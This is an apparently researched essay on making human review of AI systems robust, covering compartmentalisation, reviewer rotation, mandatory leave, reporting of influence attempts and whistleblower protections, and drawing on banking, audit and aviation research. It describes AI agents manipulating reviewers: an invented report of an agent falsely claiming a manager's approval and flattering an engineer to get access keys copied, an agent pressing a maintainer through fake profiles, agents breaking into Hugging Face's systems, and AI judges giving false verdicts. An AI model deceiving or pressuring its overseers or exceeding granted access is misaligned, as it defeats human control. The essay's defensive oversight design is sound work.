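Companies can divide information as well as duties, giving each person access only to the information their work requires. This is called compartmentalisation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes what it would involve at five levels of security. The report is about stopping spies and thieves from taking the techniques that AI companies use to build models, and does not cover whether a model might influence its reviewers. Its evidence comes from a workshop with 20 specialists, eight interviews and a literature review.

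A fictional example illustrates the burden of dividing information into compartments. Dr. Chen chooses training data and needs to know how it affects another team's secret training method. In a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel. At the second level, Dr. Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. By the fourth level, two authorised people must approve the summary before it reaches her. At the fifth, she does not know who works on the method. Administrators pass on her request, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her on removable media under a two-person rule.

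Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels to be a small burden. The third would noticeably restrict daily work, and the top two would probably change how the whole company operates, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The specialists they consulted mostly agreed that strong security was needed against the most capable adversaries and would be expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth it for a given company. Nobody estimated how much time or money it would take.

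Dr. Chen can do her job with a summary, but compartments that limit a reviewer to a summary also make the reviewer easier to mislead, especially if a model wrote the summary. An AI company should therefore restrict what its reviewers can do more tightly than what they can read. A transcript reader might have access to every log and every earlier flag but no power to change an agent's permissions. That access would give the reader more information that could leak, so a company more worried about spies than about its own models might reasonably choose differently.

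AI tools can also undo a division of duties that works well among people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal assistants with broad access to a company's code might reveal protected information to unauthorised employees. A model's influence could cross the same boundaries. If the engineers who build a model, the testers who question it and the people who clear its flags all ask copies of it for help, the model has a part in all three duties. To prevent this, the people who clear flags could use another developer's model, or no model at all.

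## Whether moving staff between posts helps

Rotation replaces one reviewer with another over time, rather than having two check the same decision at once, so the company pays only one reviewer at a time. It can break up rapport between a reviewer and a model before it grows strong, and bring in someone who still notices things the previous reviewer had stopped noticing. It can also expose something the previous reviewer hid, or push them to disclose it before they leave.

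A company needs to know whether it is moving staff to expose hidden problems or to make reviewers less fond of the model, because the two aims call for different arrangements. A two-week absence may be enough to expose a hidden problem, but a reviewer who returns after two weeks will probably be about as fond of the model as before.

### Mandatory leave in banks

Banks send staff away mainly to expose wrongdoing. The Federal Reserve expects US banks to keep employees in sensitive posts, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks (*Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions*, 2025). Its covering letter, first sent in 1996 after illegal activity caused large trading losses, gives the reason that "most frauds or embezzlements require the continual presence of the wrongdoer". BankersOnline's *What Is Required for Vacations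 by the FDIC?* quotes similar advice from another US bank supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. An embezzler usually has to be at work to alter records and answer questions from customers and colleagues.

The absence must last long enough for all pending transactions to clear. During it, the bank must cut off the employee's remote access, and colleagues may not carry out the employee's instructions. Most importantly, someone else must do the employee's daily work, because that is how unusual activity comes to light. Managers can grant exceptions but must document them and tell the internal auditors. The Federal Reserve gives no figures on how many frauds the practice has uncovered, so the argument for it is based on how embezzlement works.

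An AI company could copy the rule cheaply. If an agent stopped at the same permission check every morning until its usual approver let it continue, a stand-in would notice within a day or two and ask why. The company would also have to stop the agent from messaging the absent approver.

A stand-in can expose an absent embezzler because false accounts stop balancing unless someone keeps adjusting them. A lenient reviewer's bad approvals need no such upkeep and look like any others in the log. The stand-in should therefore also judge a sample of the absent reviewer's old cases, without seeing the original verdicts. If 2 percent of past approvals were bad and the stand-in recognised 80 percent of them, rereading 100 approvals would give about an 80 percent chance of finding at least one.

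### Inspectors who come back

The best evidence that a newcomer sees more comes from inspections. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied restaurant inspections in Florida. A new inspector reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. Jin and Lee controlled for some inspectors being stricter than others, which could also produce a difference. They think the likely cause is that inspectors look harder on their first visit to a restaurant than on later ones.

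Factory audits show a smaller effect. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors worked for one large firm and checked for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 percent fewer violations, or about 6.2 compared with an average of 6.5. The researchers compared each factory with itself over time and accounted for factories tending to improve between audits. The firm assigned auditors mostly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending familiar auditors to the better factories.

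The effect may be smaller than in Florida partly because most of these audits used teams, and a team counted as familiar if only one member had been there before. The others could have caught what that person missed. Short and colleagues could not tell whether returning auditors overlooked violations or saw them and let them pass. The difference matters to a company because more attention would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

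The number of violations found depended more on who paid for the audit and on the auditors' training and experience than on their familiarity with the factory. Audits that the factory or its agent paid for found 8 percent fewer violations than audits the buyer paid for. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses found about one more violation per audit than teams whose best-trained member had taken two. By the study's estimates, an auditor's first year at the firm raised the count by about 7 percent, more than a return visit to the same factory lowered it, and each additional year added less.

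Experience in the job and familiarity with one factory therefore had opposite effects. If the same is true of AI review, a company should move reviewers between models but keep them in review work.

### Handovers and bad news

Rotation can also change what people report before they leave. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied 100 loan officers and 1,248 business borrowers at a multinational bank in Argentina. Officers recommended how much to lend to each firm and rated its risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5. Giving a firm a worse rating often meant admitting that their lending advice had turned out badly. The bank recommended moving each firm to a new officer after three years, so officers could anticipate the handover.

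The researchers compared these ratings with the ones other banks gave the same firms. During the first two years, the officers' ratings became more optimistic and worse at predicting default. After allowing for the other banks' ratings, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1 at the end of the second year, but 28 percentage points more likely at the end of the third, when a handover was close. The ratings improved in the same way when officers ended up keeping their firms, which suggests that the prospect of a successor was enough to improve them. Ratings that a computer calculated from the firms' accounts and repayment history showed no such pattern.

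The officers had good reason to report problems themselves before someone else found them. Those who marked down a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15 percent fewer firms. The damage to an officer's career was two to four times as large when a successor exposed the bad news. New officers lost nothing by marking a firm down in their first six months.

A reviewer who has approved an agent's work for months has a reason to defend those approvals that a successor lacks. An AI company could use this difference by asking every departing reviewer, before the successor starts reading the files, to list past approvals they now doubt. It would have to treat problems the reviewer admits much more leniently than problems the successor discovers.

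The bank's experience is less encouraging about the middle of a posting. Its officers kept quiet about bad news for much of their time with a firm. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest this was partly because the firm might recover before anyone noticed. A reviewer could likewise keep quiet about a model that has misbehaved once, in case it doesn't do so again. Handovers on random dates might maintain the pressure to report problems throughout a posting, but the bank did not try this.

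### Favours that depend on meeting again

*Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) used a laboratory game to isolate the effect of breaking up a relationship. Germany's federal government had recently ordered regular rotation in sensitive posts as a precaution against corruption, and there was little evidence on whether it would work.

One player acted as a firm and could send money to another, who acted as a public official and received three times the amount. The official then chose between an honest decision and one that favoured the firm. Favouring the firm cost the official a little and took money from everyone else in the session. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent risk that both players would lose all their earnings. The same pairs had played together for 30 rounds in an earlier experiment, but Abbink paired firms and officials at random every round.

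When the pairs changed, the average bribe was 44 percent lower, and officials made the harmful decision in 14.3 percent of rounds, compared with 43.3 percent when pairs stayed together. Officials made that decision less often partly because they received smaller offers, but also because they were less likely to return the favour for a bribe.

Later experiments agree more about how rotation affects officials than about how it affects the people who bribe them. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that officials in both countries were less likely to return favours when partners changed. Špalek (2020), in *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, reports that rotation did not reduce the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer bad decisions. If this carries over to AI, rotation might make reviewers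 harder to influence without making a model less likely to try.

The comparison is limited because the players changed partners every couple of minutes, which no workplace could do, and the game left out the cost of training replacements. A model also can't pay a reviewer. The closest equivalent to taking a bribe is probably an engineer overlooking an agent's small breaches to meet a deadline. A reviewer who is simply fond of a model expects nothing in return, so Abbink's experiment provides little evidence about such reviewers.

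### When rotation makes the work worse

People who know they are leaving may stop caring about problems that will surface after they have gone. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied crop loans at an Indian state-owned bank that moved its loan officers to another branch after about three years. Each loan was due in a single payment after 12 months, so an officer near the end of a posting knew a successor would have to collect it. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected posting were 10 percent more likely to default than earlier ones, rising to 18 percent for the last three months and 22 percent for the last month.

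The new officer's inexperience or the loss of the previous officer's ties with farmers could have caused these defaults, so the researchers looked at loans that should have passed to a successor but stayed with the original officer because the move was late. These loans also did worse than those the officer had always expected to collect. Officers had most likely taken less care in choosing borrowers whose loans they expected to hand over.

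The Argentine and Indian banks had similar three-year rotation policies but nearly opposite results. Bhowal and colleagues think this is because a successor could check more in Argentina, where firms had accounts and loan documents. The Indian farmers kept no financial records, so officers relied on impressions of who was honest, and nobody could later show whether an officer had been careless or unlucky. Indian officers did behave better when the bank had hard evidence. Near the end of a posting, they became less likely to lend to farmers with a default on record.

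Whether a successor can judge an AI reviewer's past decisions depends on what the company makes the reviewer write down. If the record shows only that someone clicked "approve", the successor cannot tell a careless decision from a reasonable one that went wrong. If the reviewer must also note which log entries they checked and why a flag seemed harmless, the successor can test that reasoning. Companies should require these notes before they start rotating staff.

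The evidence on accountants is less favourable to rotation than the evidence on inspectors. US law requires the partner who leads a listed company's audit to step aside after five years and stay away for five more. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (2014) found that financial reports were of lower quality in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two. CFO Dive quotes an author of another study, who saw some evidence that serious misstatements became more likely just after a change.

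The largest study found little effect in either direction. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used a US regulator's data on 2,385 compulsory changes of partner between 2008 and 2014. On average, audit quality did not fall as partners stayed longer, and a new partner's fresh look brought little benefit. Auditors spent more hours on the work after a change. Companies also announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change, CFO Dive reports. That could mean new partners were finding their predecessors' mistakes, which would count in favour of rotation.

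A newcomer can probably understand a restaurant faster than a large company. An inspector can bring the same checklist to any kitchen, while an audit partner may need a year or more to learn how a multinational keeps its books. Reading flagged transcripts seems closer to inspecting restaurants, as long as the reader knows what misconduct looks like, while approving changes to a large codebase is closer to auditing. A company could reasonably move its transcript readers often, but leave its code approvers in place for longer and rely on mandatory leave to check them.

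### How long a posting should last

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose a reviewer's error rate after t weeks in a post is

0.20·e^(−t/8) + 0.002·t

The first term is error from inexperience. It starts at 20 percent and shrinks by about 63 percent every eight weeks. The second is error from familiarity, which adds a fifth of a percentage point each week. Averaging the formula over a posting of T weeks gives

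1.6·(1 − e^(−T/8))/T + 0.001·T

| Length of posting | Average error from inexperience | Average error from familiarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 11.4 percent | 1.0 percent | 12.4 percent |
| 40 weeks | 4.0 percent | 4.0 percent | 8.0 percent |
| 100 weeks | 1.6 percent | 10.0 percent | 11.6 percent |

With ten-week postings, the company keeps replacing people soon after they have learned the job, while hundred-week postings keep them there long after familiarity has started to do more harm than experience does good. The best length is about 39 weeks, but the average error stays between 8.0 and 8.3 percent for any length from 30 to 52 weeks.

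If familiarity does no harm, the second term is zero and rotation only increases error. Average error then falls from 11.4 percent with ten-week postings to 1.6 percent with hundred-week postings, so the company should leave people where they are. If familiarity is harmful but reviewers take twice as long to learn, the best posting lasts about a year.

These numbers are invented. No one has measured either term for people who review AI systems, and even the direction of the second is uncertain because there is little evidence that attachment distorts judgement. A company could estimate both terms by recording how long each reviewer had been in post whenever they judged a seeded test case. It would have to start reviewers on different dates. Otherwise, everyone's tenure would rise together while the models were also changing, and the company couldn't separate the effect of tenure from the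 effect of changes in the models.

Under the model's assumptions, a reviewer's error rate is highest on the first day and lowest around week 20, when it is below 6 percent. A company should therefore avoid changing reviewers just before it decides whether to release an AI model.

### Where to move AI reviewers

Moving reviewers from one AI system to another ends their contact with a particular system while keeping their general experience in use. It may help less if the next system has a similar character. If a company gives successive versions the same name and a similar manner, a reviewer who liked the old version may trust the new one from the start. In the numerical model above, if half the effect of familiarity carried over, someone who moved after 40 weeks would begin the new post with an error rate of 24 percent instead of 20. Researchers have not studied whether rapport transfers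 between systems. Outside testers may be better able to avoid the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute tests systems from several developers, so it could move a tester to one with a different character more easily than any single company could.

Moving people between tasks is easier to arrange, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it to protect attention. It does less to limit rapport if the new task involves the same model, unless the move ends direct contact. For example, a tester could stop holding long conversations with the model and read transcripts instead.

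Moving reviewers out of review work entirely for a time breaks their contact with the model most completely, but it also wastes the most training. The audit rule's five-year absence would make little sense for models that companies replace within months. A reviewer might instead stay away until the company has retired the model they know. Engineers would need particular care, because they could leave a review post and still be in contact with the same model all day if they use it to write code.

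All these moves reset only the human side of the relationship. A model that keeps notes on its reviewers could recognise someone who comes back, or try what worked on one reviewer on the next. Kirk and colleagues found that a model's memory made little difference to how attached people became, so the greater worry is that memory would help the model choose its arguments. Deleting the model's formal memory may not be enough, since an agent can also learn a reviewer's habits from old code comments or from notes left by earlier agents. Companies would have to hide reviewers' names and the reasons for their decisions from the agent, while keeping those reasons available to the next reviewer.

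The hardest limit on rotation may be the number of qualified people. If a company has four, each assigned to a different model for 40 weeks, moving them all on the same day would give every model a new reviewer at once. The company could instead split them into two pairs and have the pairs take turns swapping models, one pair every 20 weeks, so that two reviewers always have at least 20 weeks' experience with their models. A company that assigns two reviewers to each model could replace one at a time, so that a newcomer always works beside someone who knows the model.

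Gipper and colleagues found that audit firms prepare for a change of partner through "shadowing", in which the incoming partner gets involved before the handover. This overlap should reduce a newcomer's early mistakes, but the newcomer may also pick up the predecessor's blind spots. To reduce this risk, an AI company could have new reviewers judge a batch of old cases before they talk to the person they are replacing, and explain the background to them afterwards. A company with only one qualified reviewer cannot rotate staff and can at most borrow someone from another team for two weeks a year.

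## Whether reviewers will report attempts to influence them

Second reviewers and stand-ins can catch a bad decision after the original reviewer has made it. The original reviewer may know much sooner that something was wrong, because the agent asked them to skip a step. The company benefits only if the reviewer tells someone.

A reviewer might need to report that a system tried to influence them, that a colleague seems to have fallen under a system's influence, or that their employer is ignoring a problem. A single hotline would be a poor way to handle all three. People who admit their own lapses need to know that they won't lose their jobs for it. Reports about a colleague must go to someone who won't assume the colleague is guilty, and reports about the employer must go to someone whom the managers concerned cannot overrule.

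### What cleared staff must report

The US government requires people who hold security clearances to report many of their own contacts. The rule is in ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, which the Director of National Intelligence signed in December 2016. It covers foreign contacts and unofficial foreign travel, as Jones (2017) told staff at one defence agency in *Employees, contractors must now report all foreign travel, other activities*. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) applies the same reporting rules to cleared contractors and requires government agencies to analyse the reports for possible threats.

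*The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*, a post on a job board for cleared workers, quotes a fairly specific test for foreign contacts. Staff must report a continuing association with a known foreign national that involves "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact", and any contact in which they exchange personal information, but not limited or casual contact in public. They report these contacts whether or not they suspect that the other person is a spy or that their own judgement has suffered, and someone else decides what the facts mean.

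AI companies should copy that last feature but not the test itself. A tester may have to exchange personal information with a model every day, and attachment is too common to be a useful trigger, as the month-long British trial suggested. It would be better to base reports on what the system does. Reviewers could report whenever a system gives a reason to skip a check, asks them to keep something from colleagues, claims that somebody else has already approved a request, or offers or threatens anything.

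Reviewers should also report approaches that seem to come from people. ODNI's *SEAD 3 Toolkit* includes a poster warning that foreign intelligence services pose as legitimate contacts or colleagues. The agent that pressed an open-source maintainer through fake profiles in July 2026 did much the same. The maintainer could not have reported this as contact with an AI system because he had no way of knowing an AI was behind the profiles.

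A drawback of SEAD 3 is that employees disclose embarrassing information to the people who decide whether they keep their clearance, and losing a clearance can end a career.

### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation deals with this problem by separating the people who collect reports from the people who punish. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme in 1975 for pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety problems, but many were wary of admitting mistakes to their regulator. Since 1976, NASA has received the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares its findings, and sends the reporter a dated slip as proof of filing.

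The slip gives some protection if the FAA discovers the violation another way. The FAA can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person filed a report within ten days and meets several other conditions. For example, the violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime or an accident. Someone with another violation in the previous five years doesn't qualify.

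If an AI company copied these conditions, which protect only people who report accidental violations, it would leave out the reviewers it most needs to hear from. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace does so by accident, but a reviewer persuaded by a model approves the request on purpose. The company would also have to protect reviewers who report deliberate decisions, as long as they made them in good faith and didn't hide or alter any records.

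Anonymity is also harder to provide. A pilot is one of hundreds of thousands, while a company may have only four people who test a particular model, so removing the name from a report would do little to hide who wrote it. An outside body that collected reports from several companies could better protect reporters' identities and would notice if the same tactic appeared at more than one company. It would need confidential information about unreleased models, which the companies may not want to share.

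### An example of a report

This invented report comes from an engineer who approves an agent's actions.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | Five hours into a data-migration task, the agent paused for permission to copy access keys to a second computing cluster. Its note said my manager had already agreed. |
| What the system asked for | Approval without the usual ticket, because a ticket would delay the whole team. It added that I was more sensible than the last reviewer. |
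| What the reviewer did | I approved the request at 16:43. I felt uneasy and phoned my manager at 16:55, who had agreed to nothing. I withdrew the permission at 16:58 and filed this report at 17:20. |
| Evidence | Session number, the agent's note and the relevant log entries. |
| Who reads it | A security officer outside the project reads it today and checks whether anyone used the keys. Researchers who study the model get a copy without my name. |
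| What happens to the reviewer | No penalty. I can ask for other work tomorrow, and a colleague will reread a sample of this week's approvals. |

The engineer gave in for 15 minutes, and the report is more useful because the engineer admitted it. A form limited to attempts the reviewer had resisted would have missed the open permission. The form also doesn't require the engineer to say whether the agent lied. The agent may have misread an old message from the manager, and an engineer in the middle of a task can't easily tell a mistake from a lie.

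When an agent compares a reviewer favourably with the previous one, the remark suggests that it can see who reviewed its earlier work, though it might seem like harmless flattery. One report can't show whether the agent is using that knowledge, but a researcher who reads ten might see that it makes the same comparison with every reviewer.

The manager in this example knows from the phone call who filed the report, so the company can't promise secrecy. It should instead promise not to let the manager use the incident in an appraisal.

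The company should store the reports where its AI agents cannot read them, because the reports describe which attempts at influence worked and on whom. The monitored system should not sort them either. Lynch and colleagues found that AI judges gave false verdicts when they disliked the consequences, and a report about a model's conduct could lead its developer to retrain it.

### What silence means

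Reviewers are least likely to report influence that has worked, because someone who accepted a bad argument may remember it only as a good reason. Those who rejected the argument remember it as an attempt to persuade them, so reports make a model look less persuasive than it is.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to get reviewers to skip a check and succeeds in 20. If reviewers report 60 percent of the failed attempts and 10 percent of the successful ones, the company receives 48 reports of failures and two of successes. The success rate among reported attempts is 4 percent, while the true rate is 20 percent. If a newer model succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts, the company would receive only 30 reports, and a manager who compared the totals would think the problem had shrunk.

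A company could correct for this by testing whether people report attempts, not just whether they catch mistakes. Staff could write a note in the agent's style asking the reviewer to skip a ticket, place the note in an ordinary task, and block the action if the reviewer approves it. With enough of these tests, the company would know how often people report attempts they resisted and how often they report attempts that worked, and could adjust its totals. In the example, dividing the 48 reported failures by 0.6 and the two reported successes by 0.1 recovers the actual totals of 80 and 20. The estimate of successes would be very rough, though, because it is based on only two reports.

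Ditz and colleagues recommend exercises to give staff practice in both recognising and reporting manipulation. Practice might make reporting more automatic, which would help with triggers like "the agent asked me to skip a ticket" because reviewers can recognise them without feeling manipulated. Training cannot do much if a reviewer disagrees that the trigger should apply.

Software could report some possible attempts at influence without relying on reviewers to come forward. For example, if an agent's request mentions a colleague's approval, the system could automatically file a report and ask that colleague to confirm the approval. Reviewers' own reports would then matter most for things software is likely to miss, such as a tester's impression that a model keeps bringing up its own release.

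Too many reports would also be a problem. Anthropic's contractors produced about 133 million exchanges in a year. If one exchange in 10,000 prompted a report, the company would receive about 256 a week, five times the number of transcripts its researchers read by hand. Contractors could instead flag a message with one click, and staff could read a sample. The company could require full reports only from people who can approve an action or influence a release. Reviewers who had already reported a recurring behavior in a model would need to report it again only if it changed.

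### Reporting a colleague

Coworkers might notice that a reviewer is being influenced when the reviewer can't, but they often don't report it. PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel-security research centre, studied why. In *Improving Supervisor and Co-Worker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (2003), Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies found that people were willing to report a colleague who gave classified documents to an outsider. They were much less willing to report drinking, debt or emotional trouble, because they didn't see how these related to security. The centre later drew up a shorter list of behaviours clearly connected to espionage.

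Influence would be particularly hard to report at an AI company, where its early signs look like ordinary opinions. Many engineers speak warmly of a model or think its safety checks are excessive. If staff were asked to report such colleagues, they would make many complaints about personality and politics, and people would soon learn to keep their views private.

A better list would contain acts that a colleague can see and an investigator can check. Examples include clearing flags on one's own agent, telling a model who rejected its work, or repeatedly sending requests to the most lenient approver. Staff would have a reason to report these acts whether the cause was attachment, a deadline or carelessness.

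Most reports that a colleague is under a model's influence would be about people whose judgement is sound. Suppose two of a company's 100 reviewers are under a model's influence. Each of these two has a 50 percent chance of being reported by colleagues, and each of the other 98 has a 5 percent chance. The company can then expect one correct report and about five mistaken ones. If it first responds to a report by suspending the reviewer or interviewing them about their loyalty, it will usually do so to the wrong person.

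The company could start with a blind rereading of the reviewer's past approvals, as a stand-in would do during mandatory leave. This would often clear the reviewer before they suffered any harm, without anyone having to ask what they believe. If the approvals were worse than other people's, the company could move the reviewer to other work without blame, as the nuclear programme allows, and look for the cause afterwards.

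Coworker reporting also assumes that the coworkers have not been influenced in the same way. This is less likely when the whole team uses the same model every day. If the model has persuaded all of them that a check is pointless, nobody will think it odd when one of them skips it.

### When the employer is the problem

In a recent example of the third kind of report, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, months before agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this from a letter, citing the New York Times, that 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives sent to OpenAI on 29 October. The executives reportedly answered that slower testing would have delayed the launches.

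These employees seem to have done what any reporting policy would ask. They noticed a gap and warned people with the power to close it, in time to act. Those people also wanted the tests to finish quickly, so better training or an easier reporting form would not have helped. A report like this also needs to go to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date, such as a board committee or a regulator.

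California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates on any investigation, and share reports with directors and officers at least every quarter.

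The act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This should include most transcript readers and testers, but may not include an engineer who approves an agent's actions while building a product. It excludes outside contractors. The act also limits what these employees can report, and a complaint that reviewers approve everything unread might not count as a specific and substantial danger. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so if the framework promised careful human review, the same complaint could describe a violation. Companies that publish detailed staffing procedures would therefore give their employees a stronger legal basis to complain when managers ignore those procedures.

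The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects more people, including self-employed contractors and job applicants, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. An employer must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond within three months. People can also report directly to the authorities. The directive can protect someone who goes public, for instance when earlier reports brought no proper action or the public faces imminent danger. It is less clear how much the directive would help someone who works for an American company in San Francisco.

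Companies have their own reporting channels. In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, and it runs a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised staff a way to tell a designated officer anonymously if the company was breaking that policy. These channels are quick and can handle confidential details, but the company decides what to do with the report.

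In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent organisations with relevant expertise. SB 53 has since protected reports to regulators, but not those to independent safety organisations, which often understand the models better than regulators do.

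### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the week of 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang managed a programme on the safety team. All three had worked on, or publicly argued for, keeping it possible to monitor models. The dispute that followed the dismissals was partly about contact with outside groups such as METR.

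OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). An internal memo read, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

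The three dispute this. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the norms of the time and that, during the investigation, OpenAI was still writing the policies for it.

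Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, but it may have evidence that it cannot share, and it has good reason to guard technical secrets. The three have an interest in presenting their conduct favourably. The House members' letter says OpenAI reportedly found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with a researcher at another safety group. They may have been hiding something, but many people use the setting for ordinary privacy.

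Wang's account bears most directly on whether reviewers will report their own mistakes. She says she had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that the IT department didn't remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes, and that OpenAI later gave her access to the email as the reason for her dismissal. If her account is complete, she made the kind of prompt report that a no-penalty system is meant to encourage. Even if it isn't, colleagues who have heard only her version may decide not to report their own accidents.

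The law would probably not have protected the contacts with outside groups. In Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI explains that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection, and he withholds judgement on the dismissals.

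Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI told staff it agreed with the recommendations. With a written list of approved contacts and permitted subjects, employees would know what was safe, and the company could enforce its limits without seeming to invent them afterwards.

Companies could also make dismissals easier to trust. In the nuclear programme, staff who lose their certification get written reasons and a review by a more senior official. Korbak says he received nothing in writing. An AI company could guarantee written reasons and a review by a board committee to anyone it dismisses who has recently filed a safety report. The committee could examine confidential evidence and uphold the dismissal if it was justified.

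### Opinions about the model

Some reviewers will come to think that a model deserves moral consideration. Staff who handle reports of influence could easily treat that opinion as a sign that the model has influenced the reviewer, as critics might have done with Blake Lemoine's view of LaMDA. This would be unfair to reviewers who had reached the view by careful thought. It would also weaken security, because reviewers who expected an investigation would stop mentioning their views, and the company would not know to assign a second reader to decisions where those views mattered.

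One way to tell an opinion from a breach is to ask whether the same act would break the rules if the reviewer held the opposite opinion. A tester can write a memo for or against retraining a model without breaking any rule. Changing a transcript's label is a breach whether the tester does it to prevent the retraining or because they dislike the model and want it withdrawn.

The reporting form could have two parts. The first part, a record of what the system and the reviewer did, would go to security staff. The second part, for any view the reviewer has about the model's welfare, would go to researchers who work on model welfare and have no say over the reviewer's access or career. They would have to answer the reviewer, as they would with any other research concern. A reviewer could fill in only the second part without the company opening a security case.

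The line is harder to keep when a reviewer's opinion bears on a decision they are about to make. Even an honest reviewer may hesitate to switch off a model in an emergency if they believe that doing so would be a serious wrong. Before any emergency arises, the company could ask everyone with that power whether they would use it, and reassign anyone who says no without recording why. Someone who would refuse can still do excellent work in a role that doesn't require it.
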